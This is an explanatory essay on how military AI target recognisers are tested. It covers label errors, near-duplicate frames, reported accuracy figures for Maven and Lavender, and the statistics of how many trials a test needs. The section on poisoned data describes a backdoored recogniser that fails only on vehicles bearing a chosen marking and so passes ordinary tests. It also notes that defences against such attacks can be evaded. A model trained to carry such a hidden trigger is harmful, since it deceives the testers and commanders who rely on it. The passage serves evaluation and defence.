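Wrong labels in a training set make a model worse, but a sound test can still reveal this. If the test set contains wrong labels, its results are less reliable, and a worse model can score higher than a better one.

In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 images, labellers have mislabelled 50 water trucks as "launchers". Model A correctly identifies those 50 trucks and gets 912 of the other 950 images right, so its true accuracy is 96.2%. Its test score is only 91.2%, because its 50 correct answers don't match the labels. Model B was trained on data from the same labellers and repeats their mistake. Its true accuracy is 89.3%, but its test score is 94.3%, because its 50 wrong answers match the labels. A programme that relies on these scores will field model B, which would send 50 water trucks to the targeting queue.

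Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how common label errors were in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. A program flagged examples whose labels had low probability according to a trained model. Five paid workers then checked each flagged example, or a sample of them in the largest sets. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. In the ImageNet validation set, which researchers commonly use to compare image classifiers, the figure was about 6%.

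Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of the models. But on the mislabelled examples, larger models reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, as model B does. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that on ImageNet, a smaller network would overtake a larger one on the corrected labels if mislabelled examples became 6% more prevalent.

More recent work suggests that automatic searches of this kind miss most of the errors in some collections. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that seven people spent about two years reviewing scanned documents and found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the test pages. The method that Northcutt and colleagues used estimated the error rate at 2.0 to 6.0% and found at most 23% of the wrong labels. It relies on a model trained on the same labels it is checking, so if a mistake is common enough, the model learns it and no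 longer rates the wrong label as unlikely.

Penquitt and colleagues found that the main problem in object-detection data was unlabelled objects. In three of the four collections, the original labellers had missed between 11 and 19% of the visible objects. In the fourth, KITTI, a set of street scenes for research on driverless cars, the figure was 41.5%, though this includes areas the labellers had deliberately marked to be ignored.

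The rankings of models changed greatly on KITTI under the new labels, although Penquitt and colleagues describe them as largely stable. One detector trained on KITTI's own labels fell from 78.5 to 27.3 on a standard 100-point scale, while a general-purpose detector rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and overtook it. The first detector had partly learned the labellers' habits, including what they left out, and this had raised its score on the original test.

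Overhead imagery has similar labelling problems. Saif, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors*, compared two sets of labels for the same places, one from an existing map or algorithm and one made more carefully. For floods, an emergency service's maps and an expert's relabelling disagreed on only 1.1% of pixels. For land cover in the United States, a coarse national map and a detailed one disagreed on 42.2%. The labels cover land, water and cloud, so these rates don't show how many vehicles are mislabelled in a targeting dataset. The military does not appear to have published an error rate for the labels used to train Maven's models.

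Label errors also build up in collections of hard cases, such as the images that programmes gather because a fielded model got them wrong. A model can appear to fail because the label is wrong, and *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that selecting images by failure also selects for wrong labels. These labels are hard to catch, and the judges in that work caught 65% of them in one comparison but only one of about 14 in another. Someone therefore has to check each apparent failure carefully before it enters a test set.

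### Clouds, tanks and copies

According to an often-repeated story, which is probably a legend, the US Army once trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network made no mistakes on photographs that the developers had set aside for testing, but it failed in the field. All the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and all those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Versions of the story disagree about the date, the army and what the network had learned to detect, and nobody seems to have produced a report of the experiment.

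A model can learn to detect tanks by the brightness of the sky, though the story is poor evidence that this happened to the Army. Training favours any pattern that reduces the model's error, and the brightness of the sky is a simpler pattern than the outline of a half-hidden tank. Testing the model on photographs held back from training would not expose the problem, because they share the same accidental cue.

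Synthetic training images can teach a targeting model the wrong features. Suppose developers have too few photographs of a foreign launcher and generate thousands more on a computer, but use real photographs for the empty scenes. The model may then learn to distinguish computer graphics from photographs rather than launchers from empty scenes. The Department of Defense's guidebook warns that developers and users typically don't know in advance which relationships in the data will be most predictive. It recommends comparing real and synthetic data statistically and checking whether the same features drive the model's answers on both. A tester can also cover the launcher in a picture and see whether the model still reports one.

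Copies of test images in the training set are another reason why a good score can mislead. If a share d of the test images are copies, the model remembers all of them, and its accuracy on new images is a, then the test reports

d + (1 − d)a

With 30% copies and a true accuracy of 70%, the reported figure is 79%.

The copies need not be identical files. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* describes duplicates that arose because people had scanned the same sheet of paper more than once. Drone video carries a similar risk because neighbouring frames show almost the same scene. If developers split the frames at random, many test frames will have a near-duplicate in the training set. It is safer to keep all the frames from a given flight or place together, in either the training set or the test set.

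### Poisoned data

An enemy may also corrupt data on purpose. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets Department of Defense rules for operational and live-fire tests of AI, defines data poisoning as an attack that manipulates the data used to train, validate or test a model.

An attacker who tampers with training data might make a model worse at everything, but ordinary tests would probably reveal this. A more worrying attack makes the model fail only in specific cases. For example, a poisoned recogniser might find launchers reliably unless they carry a certain marking, and it would pass any test whose images lack that marking. The attacker may not need to break into a military network if developers take images from public sources or send them to outside firms for labelling.

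Research on defences has produced useful tools but no general solution. Developers can record where each image came from, restrict who may change it, and search for examples whose labels don't fit those of similar images. They can also check a finished model for small patterns that change its output across many images. These methods tend to work best against the attacks their designers had in mind, and an attacker who knows the defence may find a way around it. Some training methods come with a mathematical guarantee, but only against a limited number of altered examples, and they often reduce accuracy. A reliable record of where the data came from is valuable because it doesn't require developers to guess the attack.

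Live-fire tests examine how well a system survives attack and destroys its targets. The manual requires them to include data poisoning but does not prescribe a method. The department's guidebook noted in February 2025 that no official guidance existed on how to meet the department's requirements for checking data. An enemy can also deceive the finished model without tampering with its training data, for instance with camouflage.

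### Who may see which data

The manual divides a learned model's data into four sets. Developers may see the first three. Testers must have access to the developers' data and also hold the fourth set themselves.

| Dataset | Who may see it | Purpose | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers and testers | Fitting the parameters | Bad labels and gaps, if someone inspects the data | Memorised answers |
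| Validation | Developers and testers | Adjusting the training process | Memorised answers | Faults it shares with the training data |
| Test | Developers and testers | Judging the finished model | Over-adjustment to the validation set | Shared faults; developers' adjustments to this set |
| Independent test | Testers and their trusted agent | Judging performance in realistic conditions | Adjustments to the shared test set; failures in new conditions that testers thought to include | Wrong labels; unknown triggers; conditions nobody thought of |

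Separate sets are necessary because a model chosen for its high score on one set tends to score lower on new data. Suppose developers train 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and score them on 400 images. Chance alone typically moves each score by about two points. If the versions err independently, the best of the 20 will score about 84%, although it is no better than the others. On a fresh set of images, it would score about 80%. Scores on the shared test set can become inflated in the same way if developers keep consulting it.

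The fourth set is useful only if it differs from the others in the right ways. The manual forbids it to have any "common instance" with them. Taken literally, this rule excludes a copied frame but allows the next frame of the same video. The department's guidebook describes a common practice of setting aside 10 to 30% of the collected data for tests and dividing it between developers and outside testers. If all the images collected for Simpson's recogniser showed missiles from the side, this practice would not have helped, because the independent set would also have shown them only from the side. The manual also requires the set to represent real operations, include examples unlike the training data and grow over time.

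Labels can be wrong even when they are kept secret. If the same firm labels the training set and the independent test set under the same instructions, it can make the same mistakes in both. To catch these mistakes, testers need different labellers or better information, such as from a visit to the photographed site.

The manual also leaves it to the programme manager, whose own programme is under test, to set up the trusted agent with the test organisations. The agent helps them create and maintain the test data. The manual's rules focus on models that learn from labelled examples and do not apply to generative AI. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the department's acquisition university, includes changes made in 2026 and still lists the manual's parent instruction under its original date of December 2024.

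### When noisy data will do

Developers can often tolerate a surprising number of wrong labels if the errors are random. Take images of a certain kind, a share η of which really show a tank, and suppose that labellers reverse each label with probability ρ. The share of these images with the label "tank", η′, then satisfies

η′ − ½ = (1 − 2ρ)(η − ½)

As long as ρ is below one half, the majority label is still the correct one. With 20% of labels wrong, the margin shrinks to 60% of its true size, and developers need nearly three times as many examples to detect it as reliably. More data can therefore compensate for random labeling errors.

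More data cannot make up for consistent labelling errors. If labellers call most trucks with cranes "launchers", a model trained on those labels will learn to do the same, and ten times as many labels from the same people would only make it repeat the mistake more reliably. Rare classes are vulnerable even to random errors, because they have few correct examples to offset the wrong ones. *Unsupervised Feature Learning in Remote Sensing* (2019) notes that the effect of label errors in xView grows dramatically in classes with few examples. A targeting team may care most about such classes, since an army has far fewer missile launchers than trucks.

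Saif and colleagues tested how different label errors in overhead imagery affect models. They damaged training labels by shifting them, making them coarser, loosening their outlines or leaving objects out. They set each kind of damage to reduce the labels' overlap with the correct ones equally, then scored the trained models on clean labels. When the overlap fell to 0.70, where 1 is perfect, models for aerial photographs of France lost only about five points on average. Random shifts did the least harm on all nine datasets compared. But in four of five cases, real label errors did more harm than simulated ones of similar size, so experiments with artificial noise may underestimate the harm.

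Shifted labels may matter much more for vehicles than for the large areas, such as forests and burn scars, that Saif and colleagues mostly studied. Moving the outline of a forest by three metres changes little, but the same shift could move a box completely off a truck. *Quality over quantity* (Hussain, Ullah and colleagues, 2026), a survey of object detection data, singles out misplaced boxes as a fault that can greatly affect both training and tests. A programme therefore needs to know which errors reduce performance on its own task before it pays for cleaner labels.

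Some faults come from the choice of labels, so cleaning the data does not remove them. "Large vehicle", one of the two classes in the first stage of *COFGA*, can be an accurate label for both a missile launcher and a bus. A model trained on that label cannot learn to tell the two apart, no matter how many examples it gets.

The problem is harder when labellers can't see what matters. They can see that a man is carrying a rifle, but usually can't tell whether he is a fighter, a police officer or a farmer guarding his animals. If they are told to label all three "combatant", they may agree perfectly and the model may score 99% on all four datasets, but the farmer will still appear on the screen as a target.

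## How accuracy is measured, and how many tests are enough

A high score can mislead even when every label is correct, because the score depends on both how well the model finds targets and how common they were in the test. Testers therefore use several measures of accuracy. The measures sound alike, but a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Rare targets

Drone images of a district might show 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military vehicles and 9,900 are civilian objects such as cars, tractors and sheds. A model searches the images and flags the objects it classes as military. Its recall, the share of military vehicles that it flags, is 90%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of civilian objects that it flags by mistake, is 5%.

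| | Military | Not military | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not reported | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of reports that are correct. Here it is 90 out of 585, or about 15%, so an analyst who checks every report will find a civilian object in more than five out of six.

There are so many false alarms because 5% of 9,900 is far more than 90% of 100. Write r for recall, f for the false-alarm rate and π for the base rate, which is the share of all objects that are military. Then

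precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

The same model has a precision of 95% on a test set in which half the objects are military. Developers use such balanced sets because a random sample of countryside contains hardly any missile launchers. If objects look the same in the field as in the test, recall and the false-alarm rate will be the same too, but precision also depends on the base rate, so testers have to recalculate it with an estimate of the base rate where the model will be used. A precision of 90% in this district would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, or ten false alarms among 9,900 non-military objects.

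Base rates also explain why some officers would accept a weaker algorithm at sea than in a city. Sources made this argument to Katrina Manson while she was writing a book about Project Maven (Bateman and Manson, 2026, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*). In a war with China, commanders might give civilian ships time to leave a section of sea and then treat everything in it as hostile. Clearing the area raises π, which raises precision even if the algorithm stays the same. But this works only if the civilians have left, and American ships there can still cause false alarms.

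Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is the least useful measure for rare targets. The model in the table has an accuracy of 95%, but a model that never reported a target would score 99%.

Even precision and recall describe a model at only one setting of its threshold, the score above which it reports an object. If a higher threshold cut recall to 70% and the false-alarm rate to 0.5%, the model would report 70 military vehicles and about 50 civilian objects. It would miss 20 more military vehicles but spare the analysts about 445 false alarms. Which setting is better depends on what happens after a report. A commander looking for launchers that are about to fire may prefer the lower threshold if analysts have time to examine all 585 reports properly.

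An object detector doesn't work through a fixed list of objects, so testers can't easily count the things it correctly ignored, and they often report false alarms per image or per square kilometre instead. They also decide how closely a box must match the true one, and whether to score every video frame or every vehicle. A model that finds a tank in only one of the ten frames that show it has a recall of 10% by frame, but 100% by vehicle. Neither figure measures errors in location, and a detector can recognise a tank correctly while the system places it on the wrong side of a street. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, a commentary on Manson's book, mentions output from Maven's targeting software in Ukraine that was off by as much as 50 metres.

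An average can also hide a group for which the model fails. Wiesbrock imagines a train that is allowed to overlook at most one in 100 million people on the track. It overlooks one in ten billion people with light skin and two in 100 million with dark skin. If the groups are equally large, the average roughly meets the requirement, but the system fails it for half the population. Similarly, if one civilian object in 200 in the district above were an ambulance, a model could report every ambulance as military and add at most half a percentage point to its false-alarm rate. Setting and testing the requirement for each group solves this problem.

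### Maven's published figures

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps. As of 2024, Maven correctly identified objects 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to the defence-policy site War on the Rocks, which describes these as the most recent public test results.

A gap of 24 points is probably not due to chance, which would rarely produce one that large even in a test of only 50 images. It is less clear what the 60% measures. It could be recall, meaning Maven missed four objects in ten, or precision, meaning four in ten of its boxes were wrong. The testers may instead have had people and software identify the same vehicles. In that case the figure leaves out false alarms in empty countryside, which could well be the most common mistake in use.

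Two accounts of Maven's first months show how much the choice of measure can matter. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a Defense One report that the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began in the Middle East. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's detections were incorrect in early use by special operators in Somalia.

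These accounts concern different places, but both could be true of a single model. A model that correctly classifies 80% of the objects that matter and 80% of those that don't has an accuracy of 80%. But if fewer than one object in five matters, more than half of its detections are wrong.

*Point, click, destroy*, another review of the book, gives more recent figures. Models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Engineers call this a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it processes in use. The 40-point drop is larger than the 2024 gap between Maven and human analysts, so the location of a test can affect the score more than whether a person or a machine does the task.

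In Ukraine, snow and tanks with their turrets blown off also confused the algorithms. Manson told Bateman that the team there collected new satellite images and had the models retrained overnight, and the models then began to find Russian tanks. Poor scores can therefore be temporary, and the 2024 figures may be well out of date. CSIS reported in 2026 that by all accounts the Maven Smart System had improved dramatically since 2024, but the measures it gives are of speed and staffing. War on the Rocks notes that the Pentagon has no independent benchmark to track the gap between Maven and its analysts, so nobody outside the programme can tell whether that gap has closed.

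A model that is less accurate than an analyst may still be worth using, because it can search far more imagery. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day's imagery from its satellites. If analysts recognise 84% of tanks but have time for only 5% of the images, they will find about 42 tanks out of 1,000. A model with a recall of 60% that searches everything will find 600. It will also raise false alarms across 20 times as much imagery, and someone has to sort through them. People and models also miss different things. Kraus recounts a raid in which an algorithm detected someone in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed.

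### The 90% figure for Lavender

Maven's recognition models detect objects, and someone can usually check the results by going to look. Affiliation with an armed group, which the Israeli system Lavender is meant to assess, is much harder to observe. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), Lavender rates people in Gaza based on their suspected affiliation with Palestinian armed groups, so that the military can label them as targets.

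Most of what the public knows about Lavender's accuracy comes from an April 2024 report by Yuval Abraham in the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. According to Common Dreams, Abraham spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. In a passage that the website iSideWith reproduces, they described a test about two weeks after the war began. Intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected, and found that it was 90% accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. The army then approved sweeping use of the system. The Israeli news site Ynetnews reports the same sequence and describes a database of tens of thousands of people marked as operatives of Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

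The staff sampled people whom Lavender had already selected, so the 90% measures precision. It doesn't show how many fighters the system missed. The sample of 300 people was large enough to estimate precision, with a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points either way.

The definition of a correct answer is a bigger problem. Hamas governed Gaza and employed civil servants as well as fighters, so a person can be affiliated with it without being a lawful target. The Israeli military's definition of a target covers members of an armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, and people who take a direct part in hostilities. If 90 of every 100 people identified were counted as correct, but 9 of those 90 were civilian employees, precision by that definition would be 81%.

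The ground truth may have been weak too. If the people checking by hand consulted the same records that Lavender had drawn on, they could not have caught the mistakes in those records. Circumstances can also change after a check. According to Common Dreams, one of Abraham's sources said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target passed a phone to someone else.

A system with 90% precision could be technically impressive and still list many people by mistake. In a hypothetical population of a million adults, including 30,000 fighters, Lavender would list 24,000 fighters and about 2,700 other people if it found 80% of the fighters with 90% precision. Its false-alarm rate would be under 0.3%, but only the later checks could protect the people listed by mistake.

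The officers said those checks were minimal early in the war. In an extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one source described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. This could catch an error only if the person was a woman. If the people wrongly listed were mostly men who resembled fighters in the data, the check would have missed nearly all of the 10%.

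The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. It denied to the Guardian that it uses any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one, and described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. In a longer statement, last updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF (2024) adds that an entry in the database can never be the sole basis for identifying a target. It says an analyst must examine the intelligence independently, an authorised officer must approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike.

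The statements directly contradict the officers' account of what Lavender does. On the reviews, they mainly describe what the rules require, while the officers described what they and their colleagues did. A rule requiring an independent examination does not show how long one took. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. But the officers are anonymous, and neither statement gives an error rate to compare with theirs. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outsiders cannot fully assess the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them. The 90% figure is therefore a credible report of what several insiders said, but a weak measurement.

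### Three thousand tests without a failure

A few hundred checks are enough to measure the error rate of a system that is wrong 10% of the time. Some failures, such as a launcher firing without a command, have to be much rarer, and testers may never see one. They then have to work out how much they can conclude from a run of successes.

Let p be the probability of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance that the system passes n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want confidence C that the failure rate is below p need enough trials that a system with a rate of p would have at most a 1 − C chance of passing them all:

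(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives the smallest number of trials that will do:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence requires about 2,995 tests with no failures (n = −2.996 / −0.0010005). Engineers often use the rule of three, which approximates n at 95% confidence as 3/p, where p is the maximum failure rate.

If testers allow one failure, they must add the probability of exactly one failure to the left-hand side:

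(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1 − C

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |

Testers have to choose the number of permitted failures in advance. Otherwise they could plan 2,995 trials, see one failure, and extend the test to 4,740 trials in the hope of seeing no more. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 trials would then have two ways to pass, and its chance of passing would rise from 5% to about 7.6%. Further extensions would raise it again.

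The failure-free test is also hard on good systems. One that fails once in 2,000 trials is twice as good as required, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure. Wiesbrock gives a formula for limiting both kinds of mistake, passing a bad system and rejecting a good one:

n ≥ (z₁√(p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the highest acceptable failure rate and p is the rate the developers expect. The values z₁ and z₂ correspond to the two risks, and each is 1.645 for a risk of 5%. With p₀ at 1 in 1,000 and p at half that, n is about 31,500, more than ten times the number of trials needed if none fail. A programme that can run only 3,000 trials therefore needs a system much better than the requirement, or a lot of luck, to pass.

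For a target recogniser, testers usually want to measure an error rate that they know is not zero. Wiesbrock gives a simple approximation for the number of samples needed, n ≥ (z/d)²p, where p is the expected error rate, d is the margin of error and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Measuring a miss rate of about 10% to within two percentage points requires 960 military objects. If only 1% of objects are military, a random sample would need about 96,000 objects to include that many. If the testers want separate figures for day and night, and for summer and winter, they need 960 military objects in each of the four combinations.

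The mathematics cannot determine what failure rate is acceptable or how confident testers should be. The National Academies concluded that the amount of testing an AI system needs depends on its context, including how urgent the need is, what harm a failure could do and what is lost by waiting. A commander may reasonably accept less certainty about a tool that sorts old imagery than about one that proposes strikes.

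### When 3,000 trials are worth 100

The formula assumes that trials are independent, that they represent the conditions of use, and that the system stays the same. Military tests can easily violate all three assumptions.

Independence fails when trials resemble one another. Ten flights with 300 video frames each provide 3,000 images, but a model that gets one frame right will probably get the next, nearly identical one right too. Statisticians estimate the loss with the factor

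1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of images per group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Even a modest correlation of 0.1 gives a factor of about 31, so the 3,000 frames are worth roughly 97 independent trials. By the rule of three, a perfect score would then support a failure rate below about 3%, instead of 0.1%.

Unrepresentative trials miss faults like the Patriot's clock error. Three thousand one-hour runs would not have exposed it, and a single 100-hour run would have been more informative.

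To get a representative sample, testers must choose cases in proportion to how often they occur. In ordinary software testing, engineers often pick cases that cover as many combinations as possible instead. These cases are good for finding faults, but their pass rate doesn't predict the pass rate in use. Testers can partly correct for this by weighting the results. In Wiesbrock's example of cats and dogs, weighting each animal's result by its share in Germany, about four cats to three dogs, gives both testers the same figure, 90.7%.

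Weighting cannot make up for conditions missing from the test, though. If the test contains no snow, the model's performance in snow remains unknown whatever weights are used. Weighting also requires knowing the real proportions, which is much harder in war than with German pets, since an enemy who learns that a model struggles with camouflaged vehicles will camouflage more of them. The test sample then no longer matches the conditions the model faces.

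The last assumption, that the system stays the same, no longer holds when developers retrain a model or update its software. Strictly, the count of failure-free trials then restarts from zero.

If 3% of the labels in a test set are wrong, testers cannot use the set to show a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 until they find and correct the wrong labels.

### A billionth per hour

Aviation authorities expect the most dangerous failures on an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion hours of flight. For a system that runs continuously, the chance of surviving t hours at a constant failure rate λ is e^(−λt), so the necessary failure-free time is

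t = −ln(1 − C) / λ

Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once per billion hours would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or 342,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years, during which nobody could change the software.

Butler and Finelli made this argument in their 1993 paper on life-critical software and then looked for ways around it. One is to record how failures become rarer as engineers fix bugs and extrapolate the trend, but at very low rates the wait for the next failure is too long. Another is N-version programming. If three versions each failed once in 1,000 hours and their failures were independent, all three would fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours, and testers could measure each version's rate in a few months. But Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that testers cannot simply assume independence.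 To establish it, they would have to measure how often the versions fail together, which again takes billions of hours.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking what an observer should believe after a failure-free run. In the simplest case, the observer starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats all values as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, Bayes' rule gives each possible rate λ a weight of t·e^(−λt). The chance that the system survives another s hours is the average of e^(−λs) over these weights:

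∫ t e^(−λt) e^(−λs) dλ = t / (t + s)

If s equals t, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000.

This is discouraging for an airliner but less so for many weapons. After 3,000 failure-free hours, the same formula gives a 99.7% chance of completing a ten-hour mission. Whether that is enough depends on how serious a failure would be and on the number of missions. A fleet that flew 10,000 such missions would have around 33 failures on average.

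### What earlier evidence is worth

These results apply when testers start with no other evidence, but they usually have some. Engineers may have proved part of the code correct, a similar system may have worked for years, or an earlier version may have passed the same tests. Supporters of Bayesian methods argue that ignoring such evidence wastes money and makes a meaningful test impossible for a missile that costs millions of dollars per shot.

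Suppose reviewers are 90% sure, because of a proof and a careful review, that a safety function has no faults. If they are wrong, they expect it to fail at least once in 1,000 trials. After n successful trials, the remaining probability that it is faulty is at most

0.1(1 − p)ⁿ / (0.9 + 0.1(1 − p)ⁿ)

with p at 1 in 1,000. This falls to 5% after 747 trials, a quarter of the number needed without the earlier evidence. The result also answers a more useful question. The standard calculation shows how often a bad system would pass the test, while the Bayesian one gives the probability that this particular system is bad.

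The saving depends on the 90% starting confidence. If the evidence justified only 50%, the same 747 successes would leave a 32% chance of a fault, and reducing that to 5% would take about 2,940 trials. Reviewers who began with 95% confidence would not need to run any tests. An organisation that wants to field a system quickly therefore has a reason to choose a high starting figure, and assessors should examine that figure at least as closely as the test results.

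Prior evidence also does little to make a failure rate of a billionth per hour testable. With the same 90% starting confidence, the failure-free time required falls from 342,000 years to about 85,000. Littlewood and Strigini recognised that a feasible test can end in extreme confidence only if the observer is almost that confident before it starts, in which case the test adds very little.

Earlier results can be more useful for ordinary targets. If a recogniser passed 2,000 relevant trials before its developers retrained it, testers might count each as half a trial, which would leave 1,995 of the required 2,995 still to run. Counting them fully would leave 995, and ignoring them would leave all 2,995. The right weight depends on how much the retraining changed the model's behaviour, which testers can find out only by running the new version on some of the old cases.

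## Choosing test conditions and checking the simulator

Whether a programme needs 3,000 trials or 750, its testers also have to decide what conditions to hold them in. A recogniser's performance may depend on the weather, the terrain, the sensor, the viewing angle, the type of target and its camouflage. With four kinds of weather, four of terrain, three sensors, three angles, five target types and three states of camouflage, there are

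4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 2,160

combinations. Running the 299 failure-free trials that rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 for every combination would take about 646,000 trials.

Tests of whole weapons allow far fewer trials. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the most important of these tests. The office's heavily redacted report on the F-35 fighter (DOT&E, 2024) lists eight factors for missions against defended targets, including the time of day, the range of the enemy's missiles and how precisely the pilots knew where the target was. The levels of these factors give 576 combinations, but the test team completed 20 valid trials in the open air.

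### Nine tests instead of 81

Combinatorial testing saves trials by covering every pair of conditions instead of every full combination. Four factors with three values each give 81 combinations, but the nine tests below include every pair.

| Test | Weather | Terrain | Sensor | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear | open | camera | none |
| 2 | clear | forest | infrared | paint |
| 3 | clear | town | radar | net |
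| 4 | rain | open | infrared | net |
| 5 | rain | forest | radar | none |
| 6 | rain | town | camera | paint |
| 7 | snow | open | radar | paint |
| 8 | snow | forest | camera | net |
| 9 | snow | town | infrared | none |

Rain occurs once with each terrain, once with each sensor and once with each state of camouflage, and the same is true of every other value. If the recogniser always fails when it uses infrared in rain, test 4 will expose the fault. Fewer than nine tests could not cover every pair, because weather and terrain alone form nine pairs and each test covers only one of them.

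The method assumes that two conditions are enough to trigger a fault. The nine tests contain only 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three values, so they would miss a fault that needs snow, forest and infrared together. The method also assumes that a fault appears whenever its conditions occur. This is reasonable for ordinary software, which usually gives the same result each time. But a learned model that misses 30% of vehicles when it uses infrared in rain will still pass test 4 seven times out of ten if the test includes only one vehicle. Testers therefore need many vehicles in each test.

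Design of experiments is a related set of statistical methods for working out how much each condition matters. A tester can average the three results in snow and compare that average with those for rain and clear weather. Each average includes every terrain, sensor and state of camouflage once, so the effects of these other factors cancel out of the comparison, provided that the effects of different factors simply add up.

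Test conditions may interact. Suppose the recogniser finds 90% of vehicles everywhere except in snowy forests, where it finds 30%. Only test 8 takes place in a snowy forest. The average for snow is therefore (90 + 30 + 90) / 3 = 70%, but the averages for forest, the camera and nets are also 70%, because test 8 used all of them. The tester would conclude that each of these four conditions lowers recall by 20 points, and this wrong explanation fits all nine results exactly. A tenth test in a snowy forest, with infrared and no camouflage, would expose the mistake, because recall would be 30% instead of the 70% that the wrong explanation predicts.

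Practical problems can also spoil a good design. The F-35 plan followed design-of-experiments principles and called for formations of four aircraft of the same variant. In 13 of the 20 trials, too few aircraft were in working order, so the team had to fly at least one formation with only three aircraft or with a mix of variants. This makes it harder to tell how much the variant affected the results.

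### Where the system is meant to work

Testers can choose test conditions sensibly only if someone has stated the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. Engineers of driverless cars call this range of conditions the operational design domain. It can include limits on the weather, place, time of day and type of road. For a target recogniser, it might be daytime drone video of open country without snow, taken from 500 to 2,000 metres up. Testers check the developers' claim that the system works within these limits. Users need to know the limits too, because nobody has made any claim about how the system performs outside them.

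Military test plans often cover too narrow a range of environments. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office commonly attached conditions to its approval of test plans in the year to September 2025. One common reason was that the plans neglected some environments, such as the arctic and the tropics.

A list of conditions also doesn't show how common each one is. In September 2026, Wiesbrock proposed adding this information by turning the domain into a probability distribution. An engineer lists everything that can appear in the domain and divides each property into classes, such as short, medium and long distances. Each combination of classes is an abstract test case with its own probability. If three in seven of the animals in a set of photographs are dogs, and a third of dogs are black, a black dog has a probability of 3/7 × 1/3 = 1/7. A program then draws test cases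 at random according to these probabilities.

Multiplying the frequencies of conditions gives the wrong result when the conditions depend on one another. Suppose it snows on 20% of days and enemy crews use nets on 30%. If the two were independent, they would coincide on 6% of days, but if crews use nets on half of all snowy days, they coincide on 10%. Specifying such dependencies separately for every combination of conditions would be unmanageable. In Wiesbrock's method, the engineer gives only the overall frequency of each property and a formula for each important dependency, and an algorithm calculates the rest.

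Ideally, the engineer keeps dividing the classes until the system fails about equally often on every case in a class. Wiesbrock concedes that this is hardly possible with realistic resources, but argues that a rough model is better than none. In the experiments Wiesbrock cites, even rough models did significantly better than combinatorial selection.

The worked example is a driverless train, which is an easier case than a war because a railway's signals and level crossings can be counted. Random draws also produce too few examples of rare conditions to learn much from. A condition that occurs once in 1,000 cases will appear only about three times in 3,000 trials, so testers still need combinatorial tests.

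### Camouflage and decoys

Camouflage differs from weather because the enemy chooses it. Suppose a recogniser finds 95% of uncovered vehicles, 80% of painted ones and 40% of those under nets. If 70% of vehicles are uncovered, 20% are painted and 10% are under nets, its overall recall is

0.7 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 86.5%

As more crews switch to nets, recall will fall towards 40% without any change in the model. It may never get that low, since nets cost money and slow crews down, but a tester who reports only the average recall hides how far it could fall.

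Hiding vehicles lowers recall, while decoys lower precision. If a recogniser reports 90 of the 100 launchers in an area and 60 of the 100 dummies, and makes no other false reports, its precision is 60%. A test without the dummies would have given 100%. An enemy can also alter a vehicle so that it looks like another type. Battle damage can have the same effect, as with the turretless tanks that confused Maven's algorithms in Ukraine.

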